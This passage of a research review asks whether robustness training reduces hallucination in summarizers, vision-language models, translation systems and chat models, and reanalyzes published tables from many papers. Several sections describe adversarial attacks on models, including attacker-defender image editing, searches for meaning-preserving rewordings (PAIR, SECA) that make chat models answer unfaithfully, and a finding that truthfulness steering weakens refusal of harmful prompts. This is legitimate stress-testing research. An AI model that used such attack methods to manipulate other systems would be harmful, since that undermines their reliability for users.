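| No additional training | 2.2% | 34.8% |
| Random documents | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| RAAT | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| IRM | 46.7% | 46.9% |

IRM helped the older model considerably, but on the newer one both penalties did worse than random documents. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model that already handles irrelevant documents well gains little from an explicit robustness constraint, which can also interfere with learning from good documents. An invented fact lowers the score as much as a refusal or a badly formatted reply.

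Two other papers report more success with specialized training. *Finetune-RAG* (2025) reports substantial gains in factual accuracy after training a model to use correct documents and ignore misleading ones. Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, argue that standard training often fails to teach models to do this because of how they distribute attention over their input, and propose a method that works better. Both papers aim to improve answers when the search results are poor, so their gains show that a model has learned to handle bad documents, but they don't show that it hallucinates less when all the documents are good.

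### Training against harmful prompts

Adversarial training is also common in safety research, where it is used to make chat models keep refusing harmful requests. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) finds only small side effects on general knowledge, conversation quality and willingness to answer harmless requests, but these measures don't cover unsupported statements. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) tests the reverse by shifting a model's internal activations in a direction that makes its answers more truthful. The shift also makes the model less robust, in that it gives in to harmful prompts more often.

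## Does robustness training reduce hallucination in models that describe images?

Robustness training can reduce hallucination in models that describe images, but in the most direct test, ordinary training improved results almost as much on one of the two benchmarks. Some highly robust models report absent objects more often than an ordinary model does. In this section, "robustness" means input robustness, where the input is an image.

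### Why images are a useful test case

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and writes a reply. An image encoder converts the image into lists of numbers, and a small network called the projector converts these into a form that a language model can process alongside words. A hallucination is usually an object that the reply mentions but the image doesn't contain, which makes the reply unfaithful to its source, the image.

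Researchers can control changes to an image more precisely than changes to an article. AdvSeq's word swaps can alter a text's meaning, but an image editor can add an object to an empty corner without changing anything relevant to the question. Hallucinations are also easier to count in image descriptions, since people rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows a chair.

The POPE benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The object is present for about half of the questions. The absent objects come from three sets: objects drawn at random, objects that are common in the dataset, and objects that often appear with something in the image, such as a fork when the image shows a knife. POPE calls the last set "adversarial", although the images are ordinary photographs.

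POPE's main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of present objects that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A wrong "yes" is a hallucination and a wrong "no" is an oversight, but both lower F1.

HallusionBench also consists of yes-or-no questions about images, including optical illusions, charts and maps. Some of the images were edited so that the answer a model may remember from training is no longer correct. The scores below are the percentage of questions answered correctly.

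### Training against an image editor

Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, directly test whether more robust perception also reduces hallucination. They train two models against each other. The attacker edits images, and the defender, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, answers questions about them. In the paper's illustration, a model correctly locates a phone relative to a bottle but gets it wrong when a canister stands nearby.

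Training runs for three rounds, each with three steps:

1. The attacker practises on 300 images. An edit earns 1 point if the defender then answers wrongly twice in a row, and 0.2 points if the defender answers correctly at least once. It earns nothing if it changes the objects in the question too much.
2. The improved attacker produces new images, and the defender tries each one ten times. The researchers keep the images that it gets right three to seven times, which are neither too easy nor too hard.
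3. The defender trains on these images and earns rewards for correct answers.

The researchers also trained copies of the defender on unedited images and on four fixed sets of altered images. The table includes the fixed set that gave the best results on the two hallucination tests:

| Training | VStar | HRBench-4K | HallusionBench | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.01 | 64.12 | 67.51 | 77.12 |
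| Unedited images | 74.79 | 71.75 | 67.93 | 79.75 |
| Fixed set of altered images | 74.79 | 67.12 | 68.45 | 79.09 |
| Attacker, round 1 | 75.63 | 71.38 | 67.82 | 80.07 |
| Attacker, round 2 | 77.31 | 72.00 | 68.24 | 80.35 |
| Attacker, round 3 | 80.25 | 72.38 | 69.19 | 80.00 |

Three rounds of training raised POPE F1 by 2.88 points and HallusionBench by 1.68, which Bao and colleagues take as support for the hypothesis. But training on unedited images alone raised POPE F1 by 2.63 points, so the attacker's edits added only 0.25. The lead over fixed sets of altered images is also smaller than Bao and colleagues suggest, because they compare the final score of 80.00 with 78.15 for the "strongest baseline", although another fixed set reached 79.09.

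On HallusionBench, the attacker's edits account for more of the gain, since the final defender scores 1.26 points higher than the copy trained on unedited images. All the published percentages fit a test of 951 questions, so the gap would be 12 questions. Another training run might not reproduce that gap.

The paper measures robustness with VStar and HRBench, which test whether a model can make out details in large or crowded images. A higher score may reflect sharper perception more than resistance to changes. Across all nine versions of the model, VStar and POPE scores have a correlation of 0.78, but a general improvement in perception would raise both, just as better pretraining raises both ROUGE and faithfulness in summarizers. The two scores also moved in opposite directions between the second and third rounds, when VStar rose by 2.94 points and POPE F1 fell by 0.35.

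### Image encoders that withstand attacks

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) uses a stricter measure of robustness. Its attack calculates which tiny changes to an image would most damage the reply. The attack is allowed to change each color value by at most 8 out of 255 levels, which people hardly notice.

They built versions of the vision-language model LLaVA with different image encoders. CLIP is the ordinary encoder, with no robustness training. FARE and Sim-CLIP are versions of CLIP trained further on attacked images, with their representations kept close to the original's. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as CLIP but was trained on attacked images throughout its pretraining on a huge collection of images and captions. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G had similar pretraining, followed by adversarial training on image classification.

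The published accuracy and F1 scores make it possible to separate hallucinations from oversights. POPE's adversarial set has 3,000 questions, and in 1,500 of them the object is present. With CLIP, LLaVA's accuracy is 85.80%, which means 426 errors. If *h* is the number of present objects that it finds, then

F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + errors)

An F1 of 84.93% gives *h* = 1,200. The model therefore missed 300 present objects, and the other 126 errors were hallucinations, or 8.4% of the absent objects. The same calculation for the other encoders gives the last two columns of this table. The caption score measures similarity to human captions, averaged over two datasets, under the strongest attack:

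| Encoder | Caption score under attack | POPE F1, all sets | Present objects missed | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.1 | 86.35 | 20.0% | 8.4% |
| Sim-CLIP | 11.2 | 74.33 | 37.9% | 8.9% |
| FARE | 13.0 | 77.06 | 34.3% | 8.6% |
| AdvXL-H | 32.9 | 81.98 | 22.5% | 18.0% |
| AdvXL-G | 34.4 | 82.44 | 21.9% | 17.8% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 41.6 | 83.42 | at most 25.5% | at least 9.4% |
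| AdvXLCLIP-L with further adversarial training | 43.5 | 84.80 | at most 22.4% | at least 12.3% |

(The limits in the last two rows follow from the F1 scores alone, because POPE's three sets ask about the same present objects.)

F1 seems to favor the hypothesis only among the six robust versions, where it rises steadily with robustness. The ordinary CLIP version has the highest F1 of all, although it is by far the least robust. The last column is even less favorable to the hypothesis, because LLaVA reports absent objects about twice as often with AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G as with CLIP. These two encoders have higher F1 scores than FARE only because the model overlooks fewer objects.

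FARE and Sim-CLIP come closest to a before-and-after comparison, since both start from CLIP. Their robustness training left the rate of hallucination almost unchanged but made the model miss many more objects. The model may miss these objects because the training teaches its encoder to ignore fine details that attacks exploit but that also help identify objects. The AdvXL encoders also differ from CLIP in their pretraining data, so robustness may not be the cause of their extra hallucinations.

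Malik and colleagues also continued adversarial training inside LLaVA, keeping the encoder fixed and training the projector and the language model. With AdvXLCLIP-L, this raised F1 by 1.4 points overall but by only 0.7 on the adversarial set. The caption score on unaltered images fell from 96.1 to 92.1. With ordinary CLIP, the same training lowered the caption score on unaltered images from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the strongest attack was zero.

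A model can also do well on POPE without being robust. A version of LLaVA that combines AdvXL-H with CLIP has an F1 of 86.68, slightly above CLIP alone. But an attack lowers its caption score on one dataset from 126.4 to 10.8, almost as large a drop as with CLIP alone. With AdvXL-H alone, the score under attack is 72.7.

### Making the representation stable

*Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (Sarker, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the hypothesis. It presents INFUSE, a method designed to make a model's internal representations less sensitive to changes in the image. INFUSE makes a hundred copies of each image, hides a random 97% of each copy, and averages the resulting representations. Training then moves the representation of the full image toward this average.

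The same stage also trains on text, moving the representation of the model's reply toward that of a human-corrected reply and away from those of hallucinated replies. A later stage teaches the model to match images with correct descriptions and to write such descriptions.

Unlike POPE, the AMBER test has the model describe an image freely. It measures what share of the mentioned objects are absent from the image, and what share of the descriptions contain a hallucination:

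| | Before training | After stabilization | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5: absent objects | 7.8% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6: absent objects | 8.3% | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-VL: absent objects | 5.9% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5: descriptions with a hallucination | 36.4% | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6: descriptions with a hallucination | 48.6% | 35.4% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-VL: descriptions with a hallucination | 26.5% | 20.1% | 13.0% |

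Stabilization accounts for 14% to 37% of the drop in mentions of absent objects and for about half of the drop in descriptions with a hallucination. The models still mentioned about as many of the objects in the images as before, so they did not improve by saying less.

The corrected replies could explain part of this gain. But Sarker and colleagues also found that the image part of the stage, tested by itself, lowered hallucination rates on two benchmarks. This part uses no correct answers, so practice in giving them can't explain that improvement.

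The paper includes a proof that explains what stability can and can't achieve. Let *z* be the representation of one version of an image, μ the average over many altered versions, and *H* the set of hallucinated replies. If the language model responds smoothly to changes in the representation, then

|P(*H* | *z*) − P(*H* | μ)| ≤ *L* × ‖*z* − μ‖

where *L* is a constant that limits how sharply the output can change. If *z* stays close to μ, altering the image hardly changes the probability of a hallucination. But if that probability is high to begin with, a stable model will keep hallucinating. Sarker and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not guarantee fewer hallucinations and rely on their experiments for that.

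### Strong models that lose the most

Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, compared 29 existing models on 3,484 multiple-choice questions about sets of images. The harder questions involve small or partly hidden objects, scenes that suggest an absent object (such as a kitchen without a frying pan), or more images.

On the harder questions, accuracy fell by 27.2% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 21.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two open models that did best on easy questions. Larger models tended to do better on easy questions, but size had almost no correlation with robustness. The paper describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

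However, a drop in accuracy is a poor way to compare models of different quality, because a weak model has little to lose. The questions about the positions of objects show the problem:

| Correct answers | Easy | Misleading scene | Small or hidden object | More images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.2% | 56.8% | 79.5% | 21.7% |
| LLaVA-Interleave, 0.5 billion | 15.0% | 17.6% | 40.9% | 34.5% |

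The small LLaVA model has no drop, so it appears perfectly robust, but it gives far more wrong answers than Qwen2-VL-7B on two of the three harder question types. Qwen2-VL-7B also has the best overall accuracy of the open models, at 49.1%. The benchmark therefore shows that a model can do well on easy questions and still fail hard ones, but it doesn't show that robust models hallucinate more. Its scores, like F1, also count overlooked objects as errors.

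### From images to text

Some of these gains probably have no counterpart in text. A vision-language model may get an answer wrong because it can't make out a small object in a crowded scene, and training on crowded scenes can help with that. A summarizer receives every word of the article exactly, so when it calls Nyia Parler's son by her name, it has attached a correctly read name to the wrong person.

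POPE's yes-or-no questions are also easier than writing a description, because they name the object. Bao and colleagues leave open-ended writing to future work because their method needs a clear right answer to determine whether the attacker has fooled the defender. INFUSE's AMBER results are more relevant here because AMBER scores free descriptions.

In the image experiment, training on unedited images produced about nine tenths of the gain on POPE. FRSUM lacked a comparable control, so ordinary training could also account for a large share of its improvement.

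## Do models that withstand reworded or misspelled input hallucinate less on ordinary input?

Misspelled words and reworded questions can make a model hallucinate, but a model that withstands them doesn't necessarily hallucinate less on ordinary input. When researchers compare weak models with strong ones, input robustness (called "robustness" in this section) and faithfulness often rise together. Among models of similar quality, the link is weak or missing.

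### What a few changed words can do

Before developing AdvSeq, Wu and colleagues tested how well BART withstands word swaps. In 2,000 XSum articles, they replaced influential words with similar ones and kept the swaps that made BART's summary worse. For an article about a light aircraft that came down in Yorkshire after engine failure, BART first wrote that an aircraft had crashed and nobody was injured. After they changed "aeroplane" to "aeroplanes" and "injuries" to "accident", BART wrote that two aircraft had crashed and that one had landed safely on its roof, although the passage mentions no roof.

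All three average scores fell:

| | Original articles | Changed articles | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 16.74 | 14.18 | 15% |
| QuestEval | 43.46 | 41.20 | 5% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.96 | 32.83 | 9% |

FactCC and QuestEval compare each summary with the version of the article that BART read, so the drop isn't caused by checking summaries against the wrong text. But the procedure searched for harmful swaps, and some of them changed the meaning, as the plural does here. The figures therefore don't show how much accidental typos would lower the scores. Wu and colleagues conclude that robustness and faithfulness are closely connected, but a test of one model cannot show whether more robust models hallucinate less.

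The damage can be far worse in translation. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that translated an English passage about elections and the group Republicans Abroad well into Chinese. When the passage was missing a few letters, as in "runing" and "simila", the same model produced a sentence about administrators' right to delete comments.

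### Memorized sentences and mismatched training pairs

If hallucinations on changed and on ordinary input had the same cause, removing that cause would reduce both. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, found different causes. They trained ten German-to-English models on random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs and calculated how strongly the models memorized each pair:

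memorization = average score with the pair in training − average score without it

The score measures how closely the translation matches the reference. A high value means a model translates the sentence well only if it has seen that sentence in training.

The researchers then put a common word in front of each sentence and checked whether the translation collapsed. This happened for 51 of the 100 most memorized sentences and 1 of 100 others drawn at random. The gap was smaller with other scores. With BLEU, another measure of word overlap, the counts were 42 and 2, and when only exact matches counted, they were 8 and 4.

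To study hallucinations on ordinary input, Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 training pairs in which the English sentence had nothing to do with the German one. In one version, the same 21 English sentences were repeated a thousand times each. A model trained on this mixture translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as a footballer's remark about a victory. XSum's unsupported references might have a similar effect on summarizers. Training a model to tolerate typos would not correct what it has learned from such pairs.

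Even so, hallucinations on altered and unaltered input look alike inside a model. Xu and colleagues collected 2,200 cases in which a misspelling, a changed capital or an inserted word ruined a translation, and traced how much each source word contributed to the output. In the hallucinations, a few source words contributed most, and their share hardly changed from one output word to the next. A detector based on these patterns also recognized hallucinations on unaltered sentences, and did so better than a classifier based on estimated translation quality. This suggests a shared mechanism, but it does not show that models prone to one kind of hallucination are also prone to the other.

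### Both kinds of error in the same translation models

Guerreiro and colleagues measured both in four related models. M2M comes in three sizes, and SMaLL100 is a distilled version of the largest, with only 330 million parameters. The researchers grouped languages by how much training text exists for them. The table gives the average share of translations that were hallucinations:

| | Low-resource languages: changed input | Low-resource languages: ordinary input | Mid-resource languages: changed input | Mid-resource languages: ordinary input |
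|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.213% | 2.352% | 0.009% | 0.055% |
| M2M, 418 million | 0.261% | 15.20% | 0.140% | 0.254% |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 0.083% | 12.53% | 0.035% | 0.110% |
| M2M, 12 billion | 0.296% | 11.22% | 0.017% | 0.034% |

The rates for changed input are lower because that test uses only sentences that all the models translate well to begin with.

In low-resource languages, the largest M2M model hallucinates most on changed input but least of its family on ordinary input. The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. In mid-resource languages it is 0.8, since only SMaLL100 and the largest M2M model swap ranks.

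The low-resource comparison is less fair because its two tests share only five languages, whereas both mid-resource tests use the same 19. Among low-resource languages, the changed-input test adds Afrikaans and Tagalog, and the ordinary test adds Azerbaijani, Pashto and Tamil. The ordinary test also includes translation into English, which the changed-input test does not. That difference doesn't explain the reversal, because the largest model also has the lowest hallucination rate of its family on ordinary input when translating out of English.

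A bigger problem is that hallucinations on changed input are very rare. The published rates are consistent with a test of 1,206 changed sentences per language (402 sentences with three kinds of change). If so, the low-resource column represents 18, 22, 7 and 25 hallucinations, and the mid-resource column 2, 32, 8 and 4. With counts this small, a single language can determine how the models rank. In Asturian, for example, the largest M2M model and SMaLL100 hallucinated far more often than the smallest M2M model.

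The median rate is less sensitive to such exceptions. For changed input in low-resource languages, it is zero for SMaLL100 and the 1.2-billion-parameter model and 0.08% for the other two. For ordinary input, it is 0.57% for SMaLL100, 1.42% for the 1.2-billion model, 2.19% for the largest and 2.86% for the smallest. By this measure, the same two models do best in both tests, so the reversal disappears.

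The tests also use different detectors. On changed input, a translation counts as a hallucination if its BLEU score falls from above 9 to below 3 out of 100. On ordinary input, it counts as one if it hardly depends on the source or repeats itself. This difference probably matters little, because the second detector would also catch more than 85% of the hallucinations the first one found.

Taken together, these results lean slightly towards the hypothesis, but four closely related models are too few to settle it.

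### A small model that relies on its source

SMaLL100 is the smallest of the four models but hallucinates far less than the others on ordinary input in low-resource languages. Guerreiro and colleagues offer two explanations. SMaLL100 was trained on equal amounts of text for every language pair, so common languages did not dominate. It also has 12 layers for processing the source but only 3 for generating the translation, whereas M2M has 12 for each. With less capacity for generation, the model may have to depend more on the source. Measurements of how much the source contributes to each output word support the second explanation.

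Part of this advantage might come from the detector, which uses the same kind of measurement. The researchers set its threshold separately for each model, which should limit the problem. SMaLL100's translations are also not necessarily better. For the M2M models, languages with better translations tended to have fewer hallucinations (correlations −0.80 to −0.85 in low-resource languages), but this link was weak for SMaLL100 (−0.39).

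SMaLL100 also hallucinates less than the largest M2M model on changed input, at both resource levels in the table. Greater reliance on the source could explain the improvement on both ordinary and changed input. If so, robustness and faithfulness would both result from the same design.

Further training can also improve both. Farinhas, de Souza and Martins (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models*, compared LLaMA with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They counted hallucinations on changed input and, separately, how often the models answered ordinary requests in the wrong language. "Best of several" means that another model picked one of several translations:

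| | Czech: hallucinations on changed input | Czech: wrong language | Ukrainian: hallucinations on changed input | Ukrainian: wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 10.2% | 21.5% | 21.2% | 31.6% |
| LLaMA, best of several | 2.3% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 11.3% |
| Alpaca | 2.3% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| Alpaca, best of several | 0.8% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 17.1% |

The two error rates mostly fall together, except in the last step for Ukrainian. But some of this agreement may come from counting the same fault twice, because a translation that comes out in English also counts as a hallucination on changed input if the original translation was good.

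### Reworded questions about a document

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, come closest to a direct test on chat models. They asked ten models questions about a fixed document, then searched automatically for a rewording with the same meaning that made the answer unfaithful. The attack success rate counts only answers that were faithful at first:

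attack success rate = (answers faithful before and unfaithful after) / (answers faithful before)

The table shows results from PAIR, a search method that the researchers applied to all ten models, on two of the three datasets. FailSafeQA contains long financial reports. FaithEval's documents contain deliberate falsehoods, and an answer is faithful if it follows the document.

| | FaithEval: faithful, original question | FaithEval: faithful, reworded | FaithEval: attack success | FailSafeQA: faithful, original question | FailSafeQA: faithful, reworded | FailSafeQA: attack success |
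|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 92.0% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 96.0% | 80.0% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 86.0% | 58.0% | 34.9% | 100% | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 98.0% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.0% | 60.0% | 41.5% | 98.0% | 86.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 72.0% | 48.0% | 41.7% | 94.0% | 86.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 64.0% | 59.1% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 86.0% | 12.2% |
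| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 56.2% | 40.0% | 31.0% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 53.2% | 38.8% | 32.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 52.1% | 28.0% | 48.1% | 88.9% | 86.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 45.8% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 15.0% |

On FaithEval, faithfulness before and after rewording ranks the models in roughly the same order. Much of this agreement is arithmetic, since a model that often gives unfaithful answers to the original questions has fewer faithful ones to keep. The attack success rate avoids this problem, and it shows no sign that the more faithful models are more robust:

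| Correlation with faithfulness on the original questions | Faithfulness after rewording | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| FailSafeQA | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| ANAH-v2 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| FaithEval | 0.77 | 0.36 |

With ten models, none of the three values in the last column is distinguishable from zero. Two are positive, whereas all three should be clearly negative if the hypothesis is right. On ANAH-v2, a set of questions about people, places and events, six models answered every original question faithfully, but each answered 16% to 24% of them unfaithfully after rewording.

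The results also depend on the search method. A second method, SECA-BB, lowered GPT-5-mini's faithfulness on FaithEval from 72% to 22%, while PAIR lowered it only to 48%. Among the five commercial models on that dataset, the correlation between original faithfulness and attack success is 0.14 with PAIR but −0.72 with SECA-BB. Five models are too few to tell which correlation is more accurate.

Sharma and colleagues found no general trend with model size. Among the three Llama models, the larger ones were more faithful on the original questions in all three datasets. But SECA-GB, a related attack method for open models, succeeded more often on FaithEval against the 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models (59.3% and 60.7%) than against the smallest (34.6%).

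Many of the successful attacks produced responses that most readers would not call hallucinations. The study also counts a refusal, or a claim that the document lacks the answer, as a failure. Such replies made up about 23% of commercial models' failures and 33% to 56% of open models' failures, partly because some searches targeted refusals. Invented or unsupported content appeared in only 6% to 20% of failures, depending on the method. Other failures came from misreading the document or reasoning badly from it.

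The samples are also small. The paper reports 100 examples per dataset, but all the faithfulness rates for commercial models are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50. With 50 examples, one answer changes a rate by two points. Two people who checked the automatic judge agreed with it well on hallucinations (kappa of 0.80 and 0.86) but less well on whether a rewording kept the meaning (0.68 and 0.64). Some attacks may therefore have changed the question. The paper also notes that it tested mainly smaller models without extended reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

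### Everyday mistakes in financial questions

Few users will chance on the most damaging rewording of their question. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FailSafeQA, instead tested changes that occur in practice: misspelled questions, questions shortened to search terms, financial jargon replaced with everyday language, and scanning errors added to the report. A model's robustness score is the share of 220 examples in which it answers the original and every changed version acceptably, meaning that each answer is relevant and contains no hallucination.

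The 24 models answered 83% to 98% of the original questions acceptably. Changing the questions lowered these scores by 7 to 28 percentage points, and models with higher original scores tended to lose less. The correlation between original score and loss is −0.77, which strongly supports the hypothesis.

Most of this link comes from the difference between weak and strong models. Phi-3-mini, the smallest, fell from 86% to 58%, while o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, fell only from 98% to 90%. Among the 17 models that started at 94% or above, the correlation is −0.19. These models' original scores differ by only a few points, so a real link among them would be hard to detect. As with the summarizers, general quality could explain the link.

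The benchmark also tests whether a model invents an answer when the document is missing or irrelevant. In that case, the model should say that it cannot answer from what it has. The table compares this ability, which the paper calls context grounding, with robustness for five of the models:

| | Robustness | Context grounding |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 90% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89% | 38% |
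| Qwen2.5-32B | 85% | 79% |
| Palmyra-Fin | 83% | 80% |
| Phi-3-medium | 63% | 30% |

Across all 24 models, robustness and context grounding correlate at 0.38, just short of statistical significance. Among the 17 strongest models, the correlation is only 0.06. Robustness to misspelled and reworded questions is therefore a poor predictor of whether a strong model will invent an answer when it has nothing to base one on. The most robust model, o3-mini, invented an answer in 41% of such cases.

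Kamble and colleagues work for Writer, which makes Palmyra-Fin, the model with the best context grounding. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which may have favored other Qwen models. Both concerns would make the link between robustness and context grounding harder to interpret, but neither affects o3-mini's top score for robustness.

### Questions answered from memory

A similar comparison is possible for factuality. Besides their training experiment, Yu and colleagues tested eight models on SimpleQuestions. They took the questions that a model answered correctly in the original wording and counted how often it answered a reworded version incorrectly:

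| | Correct, original wording | Wrong after one rewording | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 21.3% | 40.1% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 21.5% | 38.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 23.1% | 36.8% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.1% | 34.8% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 26.1% | 34.6% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.4% | 39.8% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.0% | 38.1% | 50.3% |
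| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 9.9% | 26.0% |

The correlation between the first and last columns is −0.97, and it is still −0.92 without GPT-5. Models that answer more factual questions correctly are much more likely to answer all five rewordings of a question without a mistake. This is the strongest correlation in these comparisons. The fact that weak models start with fewer correct answers can't explain it, because the last two columns include only questions the model had already answered correctly.

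The middle column is less clear. GPT-5 stands out, but the other seven models all fail between 35% and 40% of the time, and their failure rates correlate only weakly with original accuracy (0.13). The two DeepSeek models fail on a single rewording about as often as the smaller models do, but their mistakes mostly fall on the same questions each time, so four more rewordings add few new failures. A model can therefore look more robust after five rewordings because it is more consistent in which questions it gets wrong.

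Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that robustness follows from mastering a task. They gave nine models questions from six datasets, with each question in 24 versions that had small changes such as rewordings or extra characters. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in how often a model gave the same answer to every version.

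However, each data point is one model on one dataset, and the datasets range from judging film reviews to graduate-level science. Much of the variation is between easy and hard datasets, so the figure is little evidence of whether the more accurate of two models is also the more robust. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger answered 78% of the questions the same way in every version, compared with only 56% for the smaller. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that models can differ in this way but consider the effect modest compared with the effect of the task.

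Tests with typos provide more examples of accurate models that are not especially robust. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well models recognize what a user wants. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on ordinary input, at 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they lowered Qwen2.5-7B's. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes hurt Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as they hurt open models.

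In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy on ordinary input, at 90.8%, but was not correspondingly more robust. When the same model reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy on ordinary input was almost the same, but keyboard typos lowered its accuracy by 14.7 points, the largest drop among the commercial models tested. These three studies measure whether answers are correct, not whether a source supports them, and GPT-5.4 is no longer among the newest models. Still, they show that high accuracy on ordinary input does not guarantee robustness, even in models that were recently among the best.

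## Within one model, are the answers that change easily the false ones?

Usually they are. When a model answers the same question several times, the answers that vary are more often false than the ones that stay the same, and many hallucination detectors rely on this. But a model can repeat a false answer every time, and such errors are much harder to detect. In this section, an individual answer is "robust" if it stays the same when the model answers again, or when the question or the model's internal representation of the question changes. Most of the experiments use questions without a source document, so a hallucination here is usually a false answer.

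### Unstable answers and unstable models

Comparisons of different models under reworded questions gave mixed results, but each model's unstable answers could still be its false ones. Suppose that two models each answer 100 questions (the numbers are invented):

| | Stable and true | Stable and false | Unstable and true | Unstable and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
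| Second model | 63 | 27 | 2 | 8 |

In both models, at least 80% of the unstable answers are false, compared with 14% of the stable answers in the first model and 30% in the second. Flagging unstable answers would therefore help identify false ones in either model. But both models are right 65 times, even though the second gives 90 stable answers and the first only 70.

One reason to expect false answers to change more easily is that models guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and most benchmarks reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. A guess can change each time, whereas a well-learned answer tends to recur. In *HACK* (2025), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues generated six answers to each question in TriviaQA. Of the questions that Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) answered correctly at least once, it answered 95% correctly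 all six times. On Natural Questions, the figure was 86%.

The errors of a model can also become more stable while it makes fewer of them. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Each model answered every problem eight times. For a problem with *n* wrong answers, of which *n*ₐ give the particular answer *a*, the chance that two wrong answers coincide is

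*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

If a model answers "12" three times and "15" once, and both are wrong, *C* is (3 × 2) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. Reasoning raised the average *C* in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger. But reasoning reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average.

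### Scoring disagreement among five answers

One way to detect hallucinations is to compare several responses to the same prompt. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) explains that SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) measures how much the texts of the responses differ. Semantic entropy (Farquhar et al., *Nature*, 2024) first groups the responses by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

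A simple disagreement score comes from *HalluScan* (2026). For *K* responses, it is

disagreement = 1 − [2 / (*K*(*K* − 1))] × Σ agreement(*R*ⱼ, *R*ₖ)

The sum runs over all pairs of responses, and the agreement of a pair is the number of claims they share divided by the number of different claims in the two together. For semantic entropy, let *q* be the share of responses in each group. In its simplest form, which only counts responses, the score is

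entropy = −Σ *q* × ln *q*

Suppose that a user asks in which year Google was founded and that the model answers five times. The correct year is 1998:

| Five sampled answers | Agreeing pairs | Disagreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, 1998, 1998, 1998, 1998 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1998, 1998, 1998, 1996, 2001 | 3 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 1995, 1996, 1997, 1999, 2001 | 0 of 10 | 1 | 1.61 |
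| 2001, 2001, 2001, 2001, 2001 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

A detector then needs a rule for using the scores. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), the model gives its most probable answer, then draws more samples. It keeps the answer if at least half of the samples agree with it and otherwise declines to answer. In the second row, the model would keep a first answer of 1998 because three of the five samples agree with it.

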